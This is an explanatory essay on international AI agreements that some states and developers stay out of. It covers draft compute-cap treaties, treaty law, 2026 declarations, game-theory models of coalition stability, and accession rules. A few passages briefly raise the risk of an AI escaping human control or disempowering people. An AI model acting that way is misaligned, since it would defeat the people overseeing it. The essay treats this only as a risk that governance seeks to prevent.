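# How international AI agreements can deal with states and developers that do not join

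## What is a partial agreement, and which AI agreements are partial today?

An international AI agreement is an arrangement in which states, and sometimes companies, accept common rules for building or using artificial intelligence. It is a *partial agreement* when some of the states or developers able to do the regulated thing have not joined. The definition is limited to those able to do it because hardly any treaty includes every state, and most absences do no harm. Nuclear treaties vary in how many of the capable states they leave out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 190 states in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India and Pakistan later demonstrated working weapons, and Israel probably has them too. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a complete ban,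 has 95 signatories by Finke's count, none of which possesses the weapons.

An agreement on advanced AI will probably be partial at first. The United States and China lead the field and distrust each other, and several more countries could enter the field with enough money, electricity and chips. Drafters can borrow provisions from older treaties: rules for joining later, restrictions on trade with those who stay out, clauses that release members from a limit when an outsider exceeds it, and scheduled reviews of the limit. It is unclear whether these provisions can hold a partial agreement together, and that depends a good deal on who stays out.

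### Three designs for a limit on AI development

No treaty yet caps how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Researchers have drafted several that would, and most of them regulate the amount of computation used to make a model. Developers make a model by *training* it, which means running an enormous number of calculations over data. The size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A *compute threshold* is a limit on that total. Total FLOP is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, but it is attractive to regulate because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors might be able to find.

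*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is the oldest of three relevant draft treaties. It has fourteen articles and is modelled partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each member would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes, and regulate those above 10^21. Members would also ban human-level AI and artificial superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive work), however little computing was used to make them. They would meet at least once a year to revise the thresholds, and would negotiate an enforcement agency later. The draft contains very little about states that stay out, beyond letting them join later, and the rest of the text covers members' obligations to one another.

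Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a much more detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a research organisation whose members expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The paper proposes halting ASI development under American and Chinese leadership, potentially for decades. The agreement would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards, and restrict research that leads towards ASI. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (widely used Nvidia AI chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025) outside monitored sites. By the paper's figures, training DeepSeek-R1,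 a Chinese model that was already public, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit would allow. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other states through influence and benefits, and to use sanctions against reluctant ones. Much of their design depends on this forecast. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

Finke's paper, which he presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, is about how an agreement of this kind would end. He borrows the idea of a training cap and imagines that the NATO states and China have signed, while some weaker states with "much less but non-negligible" ability to build frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) have not. He calls this assumption pessimistic because he thinks the members would press everyone else to sign. He reviews earlier treaties, from the Washington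 Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and finds that they have rules for a state that wants to leave early, but none states the conditions under which the whole treaty should lapse because it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year term, a new body to work out when the cap can rise, and a right to withdraw at four months' notice. He includes the withdrawal right largely because of the outsiders, and would omit it if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

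The proposals by Finke and by Scher and colleagues both include the United States and China from the first day. Miotti and Wasil's joining rules do not require this.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Those rules are fairly standard. Suppose Canada, Japan and Brazil *sign* the compute-cap treaty. A signature records that a government approves the text and intends to move toward joining. It does not usually make the state a party, so none of the three has to obey the cap yet. They do take on a weaker duty under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires them not to do things that would defeat the compute-cap treaty's purpose while they decide whether to join.

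*Ratification* is the formal act by which a signatory consents to the treaty's obligations. It often requires a vote in parliament first (in the United States, two thirds of the Senate), and it takes effect when the government submits a document to the treaty's depositary, which in this draft is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Suppose Canada ratifies in June and Japan in September. Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires only two ratifications, so it enters into force 60 days after Japan's. Canada and Japan are then *parties*, states that the treaty legally binds. Brazil's congress never votes on the treaty, so Brazil remains a signatory and is not bound by the cap.

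In this example, India does not sign the treaty, but its government changes its mind two years later. The draft is open for signature only until it enters into force, so India joins by *accession*, a single step with the same legal effect as signing and ratifying. It becomes a party on the thirtieth day after its accession document arrives. The treaty then has three parties, and neither the United States nor China is one of them. The joining rules allow this. Requiring only two ratifications lets the treaty start quickly, but it risks producing a treaty that restrains nobody near the frontier of AI development.

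Canada and Japan could not have imposed the cap on India before it acceded. The Vienna Convention calls a state that is not a party to a given treaty a "third state", and under Article 34 a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. The rule for rights is looser. Under Article 36, if the parties intend to give a third state a right, that state is presumed to assent until it indicates otherwise, though it must comply with any attached conditions when it uses the right. Canada and Japan could therefore offer India access to their safety research on condition that Indian laboratories report accidents, but they could not order those laboratories to stop training.

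The rule exists because there is no world legislature. States are legal equals, and their treaty duties come from their own consent. If two states could bind a third by treaty, the third could do the same to them. There are ways around the rule, but they are of little use for AI. A treaty rule can become customary law that binds all states, but this requires wide and consistent practice, which has not had time to develop for AI. The UN Security Council can impose duties on all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision.

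A treaty normally affects a developer through the state that has jurisdiction over it, which passes a law or refuses a licence. A developer in a state outside the treaty is therefore restricted only as far as its own government chooses. An *outsider* can be either a state that is not a party or a developer that no party or commitment binds. Members still control their own conduct. For example, they can agree among themselves not to sell chips to India, and India has no say in that unless another treaty gives it one.

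### What outsiders can do to members

The most obvious harm is that an outsider builds the system the members have given up. If the worry is an AI that escapes human control, it makes little difference which country it escapes in. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how long restraint would last. If the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If a US-China agreement were not enforced on the rest of the world, the next closest actor would catch up, probably within a couple of years. These are guesses based on the gaps between countries' models in 2025, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how far the frontier is from ASI. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, so it has not obviously changed.

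Developing capable AI outside an agreement also gets easier over time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a result that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^22. A state with far too few chips to matter when the agreement is signed could matter a good deal before its first long review. The research that reduces the computation needed can come from anywhere that has not restricted it.

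A country with no AI industry of its own can still undermine an agreement by hosting developers from elsewhere. This is called *leakage*, the movement of restricted activity, people or equipment from parties to outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so a host country that attracted a few hundred of them would have a serious programme. Computing is even easier to move, because customers can rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. The United States already treats this as a gap in its export controls. In mid-November 2026, its Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and the new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,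 Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. A developer in a member state could likewise rent chips abroad to avoid a training cap.

A partial agreement can also put members' firms at a commercial disadvantage, because they work under a limit, with inspections and paperwork, and firms outside do not. If the outsiders' models are better or cheaper, customers go to them, and the members' own companies lobby to leave the agreement. Outsiders also benefit from whatever safety the members' restraint produces without contributing to it, which is called *free riding*. According to Finke, AI companies face a version of this problem today, in that they want to slow down, or claim to, but cannot because competitors would overtake them and take the profits. There is less evidence about states, and the size of the effect is unknown, because there has been no international cap for anyone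 to undercut.

Fear of an outsider can lead members to leave an agreement before the outsider has built anything. In the case Finke thinks most representative, a state that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so members would have about that long to decide whether to keep to the limit, and each would know that the others were making the same decision. A government that expects its partners to leave has a reason to leave first. Scher and colleagues foresee a similar problem when leaders suspect a secret project and consider abandoning the agreement to build ASI themselves. Even a mistaken suspicion could have this effect. Inspectors could settle the question in a member state, but an outsider has no duty to let them in.

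Outsiders can be dangerous in different ways. Almost any country with spare electricity could host a data centre, but only a country close to the frontier of AI development, or thought to be close, could frighten the United States or China into leaving a treaty.

### Who is in and who is out in December 2026

The United States, but not China, has signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature in 2024. The other broad agreements are non-binding declarations, which leaders endorse without any of the legal steps above. Neither the United States nor China signed a February 2026 declaration on military AI.

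The same two are missing from the most prominent text of the year. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The launch list covers 20 states, not the 22 countries given in press reports, because two of its 22 names are Finnish and one is the President of the European Commission.

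Britain and France were also absent from the launch, according to Hindustan Times's *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), as were Japan and India, according to Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, told POLITICO that he hopes to bring in Washington and Beijing eventually. He and his Norwegian partner chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). That makes the agreement easier to join and leaves no limit for outsiders to undercut.

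President Trump responded the next day, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). That week, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that countries pursue narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Such an agreement might avoid being partial, but only by not addressing how powerful AI models should be allowed to become.

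Companies first joined on 9 November, with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories, based on an announcement by the Canadian prime minister's office. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and all but France had already endorsed the September statement. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

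The British and Japanese prime ministers joined the Paris meeting but were not listed among those first signatories. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, but the French communiqué has no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Others can still join both the September statement and the Paris Call.

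At their summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel for incidents and the dialogue that goes with it include only the United States and China, the two leading powers. They exclude every other state, including those whose companies or data centres would matter to a wider limit on AI.

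Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. What they agreed about AI is known only from spoken remarks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, along with what AsiaOne describes as other safeguards. At a press conference, Trump claimed an agreement with Xi on AI precautions and added that his government would not allow AI data centres outside the United States. *ABD Başkanı Trump* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Türkiye, reports Trump's remarks in Turkish translation. It is unclear from them whether the data centres were part of any deal.

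The Chinese version is more cautious. In the official account that Global Times relays in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The passage states an aim and does not mention weapons or a concluded agreement. No joint text on AI appears in the press accounts of the meeting, though an unpublished one may exist. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the two presidents to meet again in Miami in December.

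A spoken agreement between heads of state can have legal force. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, but it leaves open what force an unwritten agreement may have. It is unclear, however, what this agreement forbids. In the same interview, Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered major military operations, which is a much smaller set. Neither version limits which AI models either country may train. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

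## When does it pay to stay in an agreement that others have not joined?

Economists have studied partial agreements since the early 1990s, mostly with pollution in mind. Since states join only by consent, an agreement lasts only as long as its members prefer staying to leaving. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual test, which has two parts. An agreement is *internally stable* if no member can do better by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider can do better by joining. The test comes from 1983 work on price cartels. A firm outside a cartel enjoys the high price without having to cut its own output, and a state outside a pollution treaty similarly benefits from the members' cuts without having to make its own.

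An agreement can pass both halves of the test and still achieve very little.

### Barrett's model

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett built the simplest model of this kind. Each of *N* identical states either restrains itself or does not. A state that restrains itself loses *c* but gives every state, itself included, a benefit *b*. If *z* states restrain themselves, each of them nets *bz* − *c*, and each of the others gets *bz*. Barrett also covers a case in which restraint is worth more to the states that restrain themselves. The problem is interesting when *b* is less than *c*, so that a state loses by acting alone, and *c* is less than *bN*, so that every state gains if all act together.

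States first decide whether to join. The members then choose jointly whether to restrain themselves, and each outsider chooses for itself. An outsider never restrains itself, because it would lose *c* and gain only *b*. If there are *k* members, joint restraint nets each of them *bk* − *c*, and dropping it nets them zero. They therefore go ahead only if *k* is at least *c*/*b*, and the stable size is the smallest whole number that meets this condition. (Barrett requires *k* to exceed *c*/*b*, which makes a difference only when members would exactly break even.) If one member leaves an agreement of that size, restraint would leave the rest worse off, so they give it up and the leaver loses the benefit too. If the agreement has one more member, one can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint.

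Take ten states, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5. Then *c*/*b* is 3.5, and the stable size is four.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, because restraint would net −0.5 | 0 | A fourth state gains 0.5 by joining |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | Nobody gains by moving |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | A member gains by leaving, for 4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | A member gains by leaving, for 8 |
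| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders | A member gains by leaving, for 9 |

Full cooperation would have given each of the ten states 6.5, or 65 in total. The stable agreement produces only 26, and the six outsiders get 24 of that, so every state would rather be one of the six. If the states choose in turn, the first six stay out because they know the last four will then have to join. Refusing early and publicly can therefore be a good strategy, at least when the states are identical.

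In this model, the stable size grows with the cost of restraint, so large agreements hold together mainly when there is little to gain from them. When *c* is 9.5, all ten states join, but each gains only 0.5. When *c* is 1.5, only two join, although each state would gain 8.5 if all ten did. In a more extreme example from Barrett, with 150 states, *b* = 1 and *c* = 149, every state joins and each gains 1.

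The agreement stops at four members even though Barrett assumes that every member keeps its promises, because international law obliges states to keep treaties but not to join them. Repeating the game does not help much. If ten states vowed to abandon restraint forever once any of them defected, no single state would want to defect. But carrying out the threat would mean the other nine giving up 6.5 each, and since diplomats can renegotiate, the nine would probably forgive the defector. When Barrett requires that the punishers not prefer forgiving to punishing, full cooperation survives only if there are no more than 1 + *c*/*b* states, which is again four in the example.

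Models in which states choose *how much* to restrain themselves give similar results. In these models, coalition members do more when another state joins and less when one leaves, which *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes as an implicit carrot and stick. The stick is weak because the remaining members still do a good deal. In one model of carbon emissions, ten identical countries form five separate pairs, and the average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient level.

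Karp and Sakamoto (2018) are more hopeful in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*. In their model, states cannot make long-term commitments or use sanctions, but they can reopen negotiations, and patient states may reach an effective agreement after a series of short-lived, ineffective ones. It is unclear whether AI would leave enough time for a series of failures.

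The states in Barrett's model are also identical, and the cost of restraint is the same however many join. In an AI agreement, the cost would depend on how many join. MIRI's governance team, in a post defending its draft agreement, notes that monitoring outsiders is most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the expense. Costs that fall as members join make a larger agreement easier to sustain, but they also discourage states from joining early.

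### A benefit that only members receive

Now suppose that members get a benefit that outsiders do not, such as access to a market, chips or research, and that it is worth *e* to each member. A state deciding whether to be the tenth member would get 10 − 3.5 + *e* inside and 9 outside, so it does at least as well by joining if *e* is at least 2.5. In general the threshold is *c* − *b*, the net loss a state takes on by restraining itself. This threshold does not depend on how many others have joined, so once four states are members and *e* is above 2.5, a fifth gains by joining, then a sixth, and so on up to ten. At exactly 2.5, no state gains by leaving the full group.

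*Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* similarly finds that, in a world of developed and developing countries, any internally stable coalition expands to include everyone if members receive an additional benefit. The benefit can come from sources other than trade. For example, *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a refunding scheme for members, designed so that they want to join, comply and stay.

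A fixed *e* is a convenient assumption, but many real benefits depend on who else has joined. Access to a club's market, for example, is worth little if the club is three small countries. If *e* is 0.5 for each fellow member, it is 4.5 in the full group of ten, which is well above the threshold, so nobody leaves. But an outsider gains by joining only once there are more than five members. Below that, members leave until three remain. The same rules can produce a small club or a universal one, depending on how many states the founders bring in at the start.

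### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known attempt to quantify a members-only benefit is *Climate Clubs*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015). Members of his club commit to a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods, because its purpose is to get countries to join. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions under 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10%.

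His stability test is stricter than Barrett's because it also requires that no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together. The computer starts with a set of members and picks a random group of regions to join or leave. If every region in the group gains, the change stands, and the process repeats until no group can gain. All but six of the 44 versions reached a stable set of members.

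With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff was enough to achieve over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, and at mid-range tariff rates so few joined that the average global carbon price was lower than it would have been with a $50 target. The United States joined in 70% of the versions with a tariff, and China joined in 63%.

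In one of his examples, the other rich countries have joined at $25, and without a tariff the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. This loss is *c* − *b* in Barrett's model. With a 4% tariff, the United States would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion in trade by joining, so *e* is $52.3 billion and joining is easily worthwhile. Most of the $52.3 billion comes from taxing the countries still outside, though, and would disappear if they all joined. The threat of being the only country outside would then have to be enough to keep the United States in.

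The club's failure at a $100 carbon price seems more relevant to AI than its successes. The cost of taking part rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from a given tariff stays about the same. A limit on frontier AI might require a government to give up military and economic advantages it considers decisive, and no plausible tariff would outweigh those. A modest agreement on testing or incident reports is closer to the club with a $25 carbon price.

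Economists have objected most to Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. He proposes amending trade law to prohibit retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reply that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, since a country refrains from imposing tariffs only when it expects others to respond in kind. If outsiders can retaliate, either the tariffs do not help or there are two stable outcomes, one where every country joins and one where none does. When there are two, staying out is the safer choice for a government unsure what the others will do.

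They also tested this with groups of people in a laboratory. In one version, one player's vote could link trade to the common good for the whole group. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. Groups attempted the link less often under the second rule, but they coordinated more successfully when they did, and they did better on average. Laboratory groups are a poor model of governments, but the result supports gathering members before punishing outsiders.

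*Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion using a detailed model of world trade. When outsiders retaliate, tariffs stabilise a coalition above a certain size but destabilise a smaller one. In most of the paper's scenarios, the smallest coalition that survives a tariff war is much larger than the one that would have been stable without tariffs. A small coalition that starts a tariff war could therefore lose members.

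Tariffs can also hurt the country that imposes them. A low tariff can benefit a large importer, because lower demand forces foreign sellers to cut their prices, but it also prevents some worthwhile trade. As Hagen and Schneider explain, the gain grows in proportion to the tariff, while the loss grows with its square. Above some rate, the tariff hurts the importer overall, which makes the threat less believable. Nordhaus keeps tariffs at 10% or below, where the trade losses in his model are tiny (in a club with a $50 carbon price and a 6% tariff, $0.7 billion a year against $228 billion in gains). But he worries about the wider damage if countries get used to restricting trade for good causes.

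The effects of harsher measures are less predictable. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) finds that the threat of an embargo may be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending largely on how different the countries are. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy, although it credits the threat of them with deterring free-riding on the ozone treaty.

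How much leverage members have over outsiders depends on who is outside. Hagen and Schneider describe earlier research in which even a trade war was not a credible threat to bring the United States back into the Paris Agreement, because its market power was too great. The states that signed the AI statements of 2026 would be no more able to pressure the United States into joining. A club led by the United States and China would have far more leverage over everyone else.

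### When one outsider can spoil the result

In Barrett's model, each state's restraint adds a small benefit and an outsider only fails to add its share, so an agreement that four of ten states join still achieves something. MIRI's team thinks superintelligence is different because a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel the benefit of every member's restraint.

Which of the two views applies depends on how dangerous the technology is, and governments disagree about that. Suppose that each state that builds advanced AI has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. With ten builders, the world has about a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and each state that stops adds three to five percentage points. That is close to Barrett's model. If each builder's chance is instead 90%, going from ten builders to two adds about one percentage point,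 and only stopping the last one makes much difference.

Now suppose that each of the ten states still loses 3.5 by restraining itself, but everyone receives a benefit of 10 if all ten do so and nothing otherwise. Full cooperation still leaves each state with 6.5. A state that leaves now gets 0 instead of 9, because its own project also destroys the benefit for itself, so it no longer gains by free riding. But a state that restrains itself while another goes ahead loses 3.5 for nothing, so it is also stable for no state to restrain itself. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, in which each state wants to cooperate only if the others do.

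This requires a lot of trust. A state gains on average by restraining itself if it sees more than a 35% chance that all nine others will do the same. If it judges them separately, it has to be about 89% sure of each. With nineteen others, it would have to be about 95% sure of each, so the trust required rises as cheaper methods put the technology within reach of more states.

Nordhaus briefly considers a climate version, in which damage becomes unlimited once emissions pass some threshold. He does not model it, but he expects that many different combinations of countries could keep emissions below the threshold, so an agreement might survive one departure but not several. In the AI case that MIRI describes, an agreement could not survive even one departure.

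A *minimum participation clause* removes the risk of going first. If the treaty binds nobody until all ten capable states have joined, a state loses nothing by ratifying it. Either the others also ratify and the state nets 6.5, or the treaty never takes effect. States still need assurance that all the others will join, and later that none is cheating in secret. The clause helps only with the first of these. A threshold of two ratifications, as in Miotti and Wasil's draft, gives very little assurance of either kind.

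In Barrett's original example, the same clause would not be credible. If nine states had ratified and the tenth refused, the nine would gain 5.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. The tenth would foresee this, stay out and gain 9. When one outsider can wipe out the benefit for everyone, the nine would lose 3.5 each by going ahead, so their threat to abandon the treaty is credible. In this respect, a greater danger makes an agreement easier.

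Researchers differ on what minimum participation clauses do in practice. Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum, which suggests that the clause mainly helps states coordinate and does not deter free riders. In his 2016 article *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, he argues more generally that states find it relatively easy to coordinate and hard to enforce cooperation. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice give the clause a larger role in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*. In their model, states choose the minimum before deciding whether to join, and would-be free riders accept a binding one, though some states still stay out.

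States will not necessarily agree to require every state to join. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) shows that, under a ratification threshold, many different agreements can enter into force without universal membership. According to *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, requiring full participation would be efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power may get a lower threshold that lets it free ride. Exempting the most powerful state weakens a pollution treaty, but it would defeat an AI treaty from the start if one outsider could spoil the result.

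All of this assumes that the ten states agree about the danger. Suppose one of them thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the danger is real. Joint restraint is then worth 1 to that state instead of 10, and the state must give up 3.5 to take part, so it will refuse even if it trusts the other nine completely. If the treaty needs all ten states to take effect, this refusal blocks it. If it needs only nine, the treaty takes effect, but the nine each give up 3.5 for nothing if the danger is real, unless another clause releases them when the tenth goes ahead.

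The nine could try to pay the doubter. It needs at least 2.5 to break even, or about 0.28 from each of the others, which is far less than 6.5. But a state that expects payment has a reason to exaggerate its doubts. The payment needed could also be much larger. A government that expects lasting military superiority from advanced AI would put the cost of restraint far above 3.5, and the others might be unable to afford any payment it would accept. In that case, evidence about the danger would help more than a better clause in the agreement.

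### Models of AI races and coalitions

Formal models of AI agreements are simpler than the climate models and rely less on data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a race between two states or blocs, each of which can keep to an agreement or defect and develop AI as fast as possible. If one side defects, the race starts again, and an uncoordinated race carries a significant risk of a catastrophe that would severely harm both, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. Under these assumptions, an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds as little as possible to a side's chance of winning.

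Suppose that winning is worth 20 to either side, the expected harm from a race is 6 and staying in the agreement is worth 5. If defecting leads to an even race, the defector can expect 10 minus 6, or 4, which is less than 5, so both sides stay. If a surprise start raises the defector's chances to 60%, it can expect 12 minus 6, or 6, and both sides are tempted to go first. The paper applies this to agreements that rely on verification alone. If inspectors can only observe what happens to the chips, a state might suddenly use them for a prohibited purpose, and if the main states think this plausible, the agreement becomes unstable and dangerous. By this reasoning, restrictions built into the chips would be safer if they slow a defector down.

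The model has no third state, but it can be extended to include one. Suppose that an outsider has a 30% chance of reaching the prize first if the two blocs hold back, and no chance if they race. Staying in the agreement is then worth 3.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 from an even race. The agreement therefore collapses even though neither bloc has cheated or gained a head start.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models a coalition of more than two members, which are groups of people whom AI might replace rather than states. The coalition forms only if every member agrees, and each then takes an up-front loss. The model assumes that the side trying to replace them is strong, so uniting improves their chances. Members may misjudge that side's strength or other features of their situation. A single member that underestimates the threat could therefore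 block the coalition, even if that member would have benefited from it.

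## How do states that stayed out join later?

A government that sees no danger when a treaty opens may change its mind years later, after an accident or an election. The treaty's accession rules determine whether it can then join. The founders have to write those rules before they know who will apply, and rules that attract more members also tend to bring in less reliable members.

### Open, invited and conditional accession

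Accession is *open* when any state can join by depositing a document, without the existing parties' approval. Miotti and Wasil's draft compute cap and the NPT both work this way. Open accession gives a treaty its best chance of near-universal membership, but it also lets in states that do not mean to comply. North Korea acceded to the NPT in December 1985. The treaty allows about 18 months to bring the required inspection agreement into force, but North Korea did not do so until 1992, so nobody could check its compliance for more than six years.

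Under accession *by invitation*, the existing members choose whom to admit. NATO admits a new state only if every ally agrees, so Sweden, which applied in May 2022, had to wait until early 2024 for Turkey and Hungary to approve. A member can use its veto to keep out a state that is likely to cheat, but it can also use it to settle an unrelated dispute.

*Conditional* accession lets a state join once it has met certain terms. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), existing members negotiate the terms with each applicant. China applied to rejoin the WTO's predecessor in 1986 and became a WTO member in 2001, after accepting special rules that made it easier for others to restrict its exports. A state that joins this way has usually changed its laws before it receives any benefit, so it is probably a better member when it joins. But negotiations can take fifteen years, which would be too slow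 to be useful for AI. A fixed list of conditions would be faster. For example, a state might have to register its large data centres and admit inspectors before it could buy chips from members.

In Barrett's model, members have no reason to refuse anyone, because every extra state that restrains itself benefits all of them. They do have a reason when membership gives a newcomer something it could misuse, such as advanced chips or details of how inspectors catch cheats. One solution is to let any state accept the limit at once but release the sensitive benefits only after it has passed inspections. If a single outsider can spoil the result for everyone, it makes little sense to turn away a capable applicant because it might cheat, since outside the treaty it could exceed the limit openly.

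### The Council of Europe convention

The framework convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, relies on invitations to admit states outside an initial group. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature to its own members, the EU and the non-member states that had helped to negotiate it (Council of Europe, 2024). According to a note from its treaty office (2025), the eleven non-member states are Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. All 58 can sign and ratify at any time without anyone's permission. Albania, for example, signed in June 2026.

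Every other state, including China, India and South Korea, needs an invitation under Article 31, and nobody can issue one until the convention is in force. By custom, the applicant's foreign minister writes to the organisation's Secretary General. The secretariat then consults all 46 members, whether or not they have joined the convention, and any parties from outside the organisation. A group of diplomats examines the request before it goes to the Committee of Ministers, where the member governments vote. The vote need not be unanimous, but every party to the convention must agree, so one party can block an applicant. An invitation lasts five years. A state that uses it becomes a party on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

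Article 31 of the convention requires the consent of the *parties*, but summaries sometimes get this wrong. One on LexBlog says any state in the world is eligible, subject to the unanimous approval of the *signatories*. The difference is large at present. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a status table in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU did so on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Moldova. No second ratification appears to have followed by December.

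The United States has signed but not ratified, so it would have no veto over an invitation to China. Britain would not have a veto either, but as a member of the Council of Europe it would have an ordinary vote in the Committee of Ministers. If the United States ratified, it could block an invitation to China. China could not block the United States from joining, because the United States does not need an invitation.

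A state that joins must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, Article 3 requires each state to declare either that it will apply the convention's main principles and obligations to them or that it will take "other appropriate measures" (Council of Europe, 2024). A state can change its declaration at any time. Norway chose the principles and obligations, and the EU will apply them through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures and did not specify them. The convention permits only one reservation, which lets federal states limit their obligations to fit the division of powers between central and regional governments.

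Parties from outside the organisation must also help pay for the meetings of the parties, and each agrees its contribution with the Committee of Ministers. A party expelled from the organisation for serious human rights violations may lose some or all of its role in those meetings, so the members keep some control over who takes part after a state has joined.

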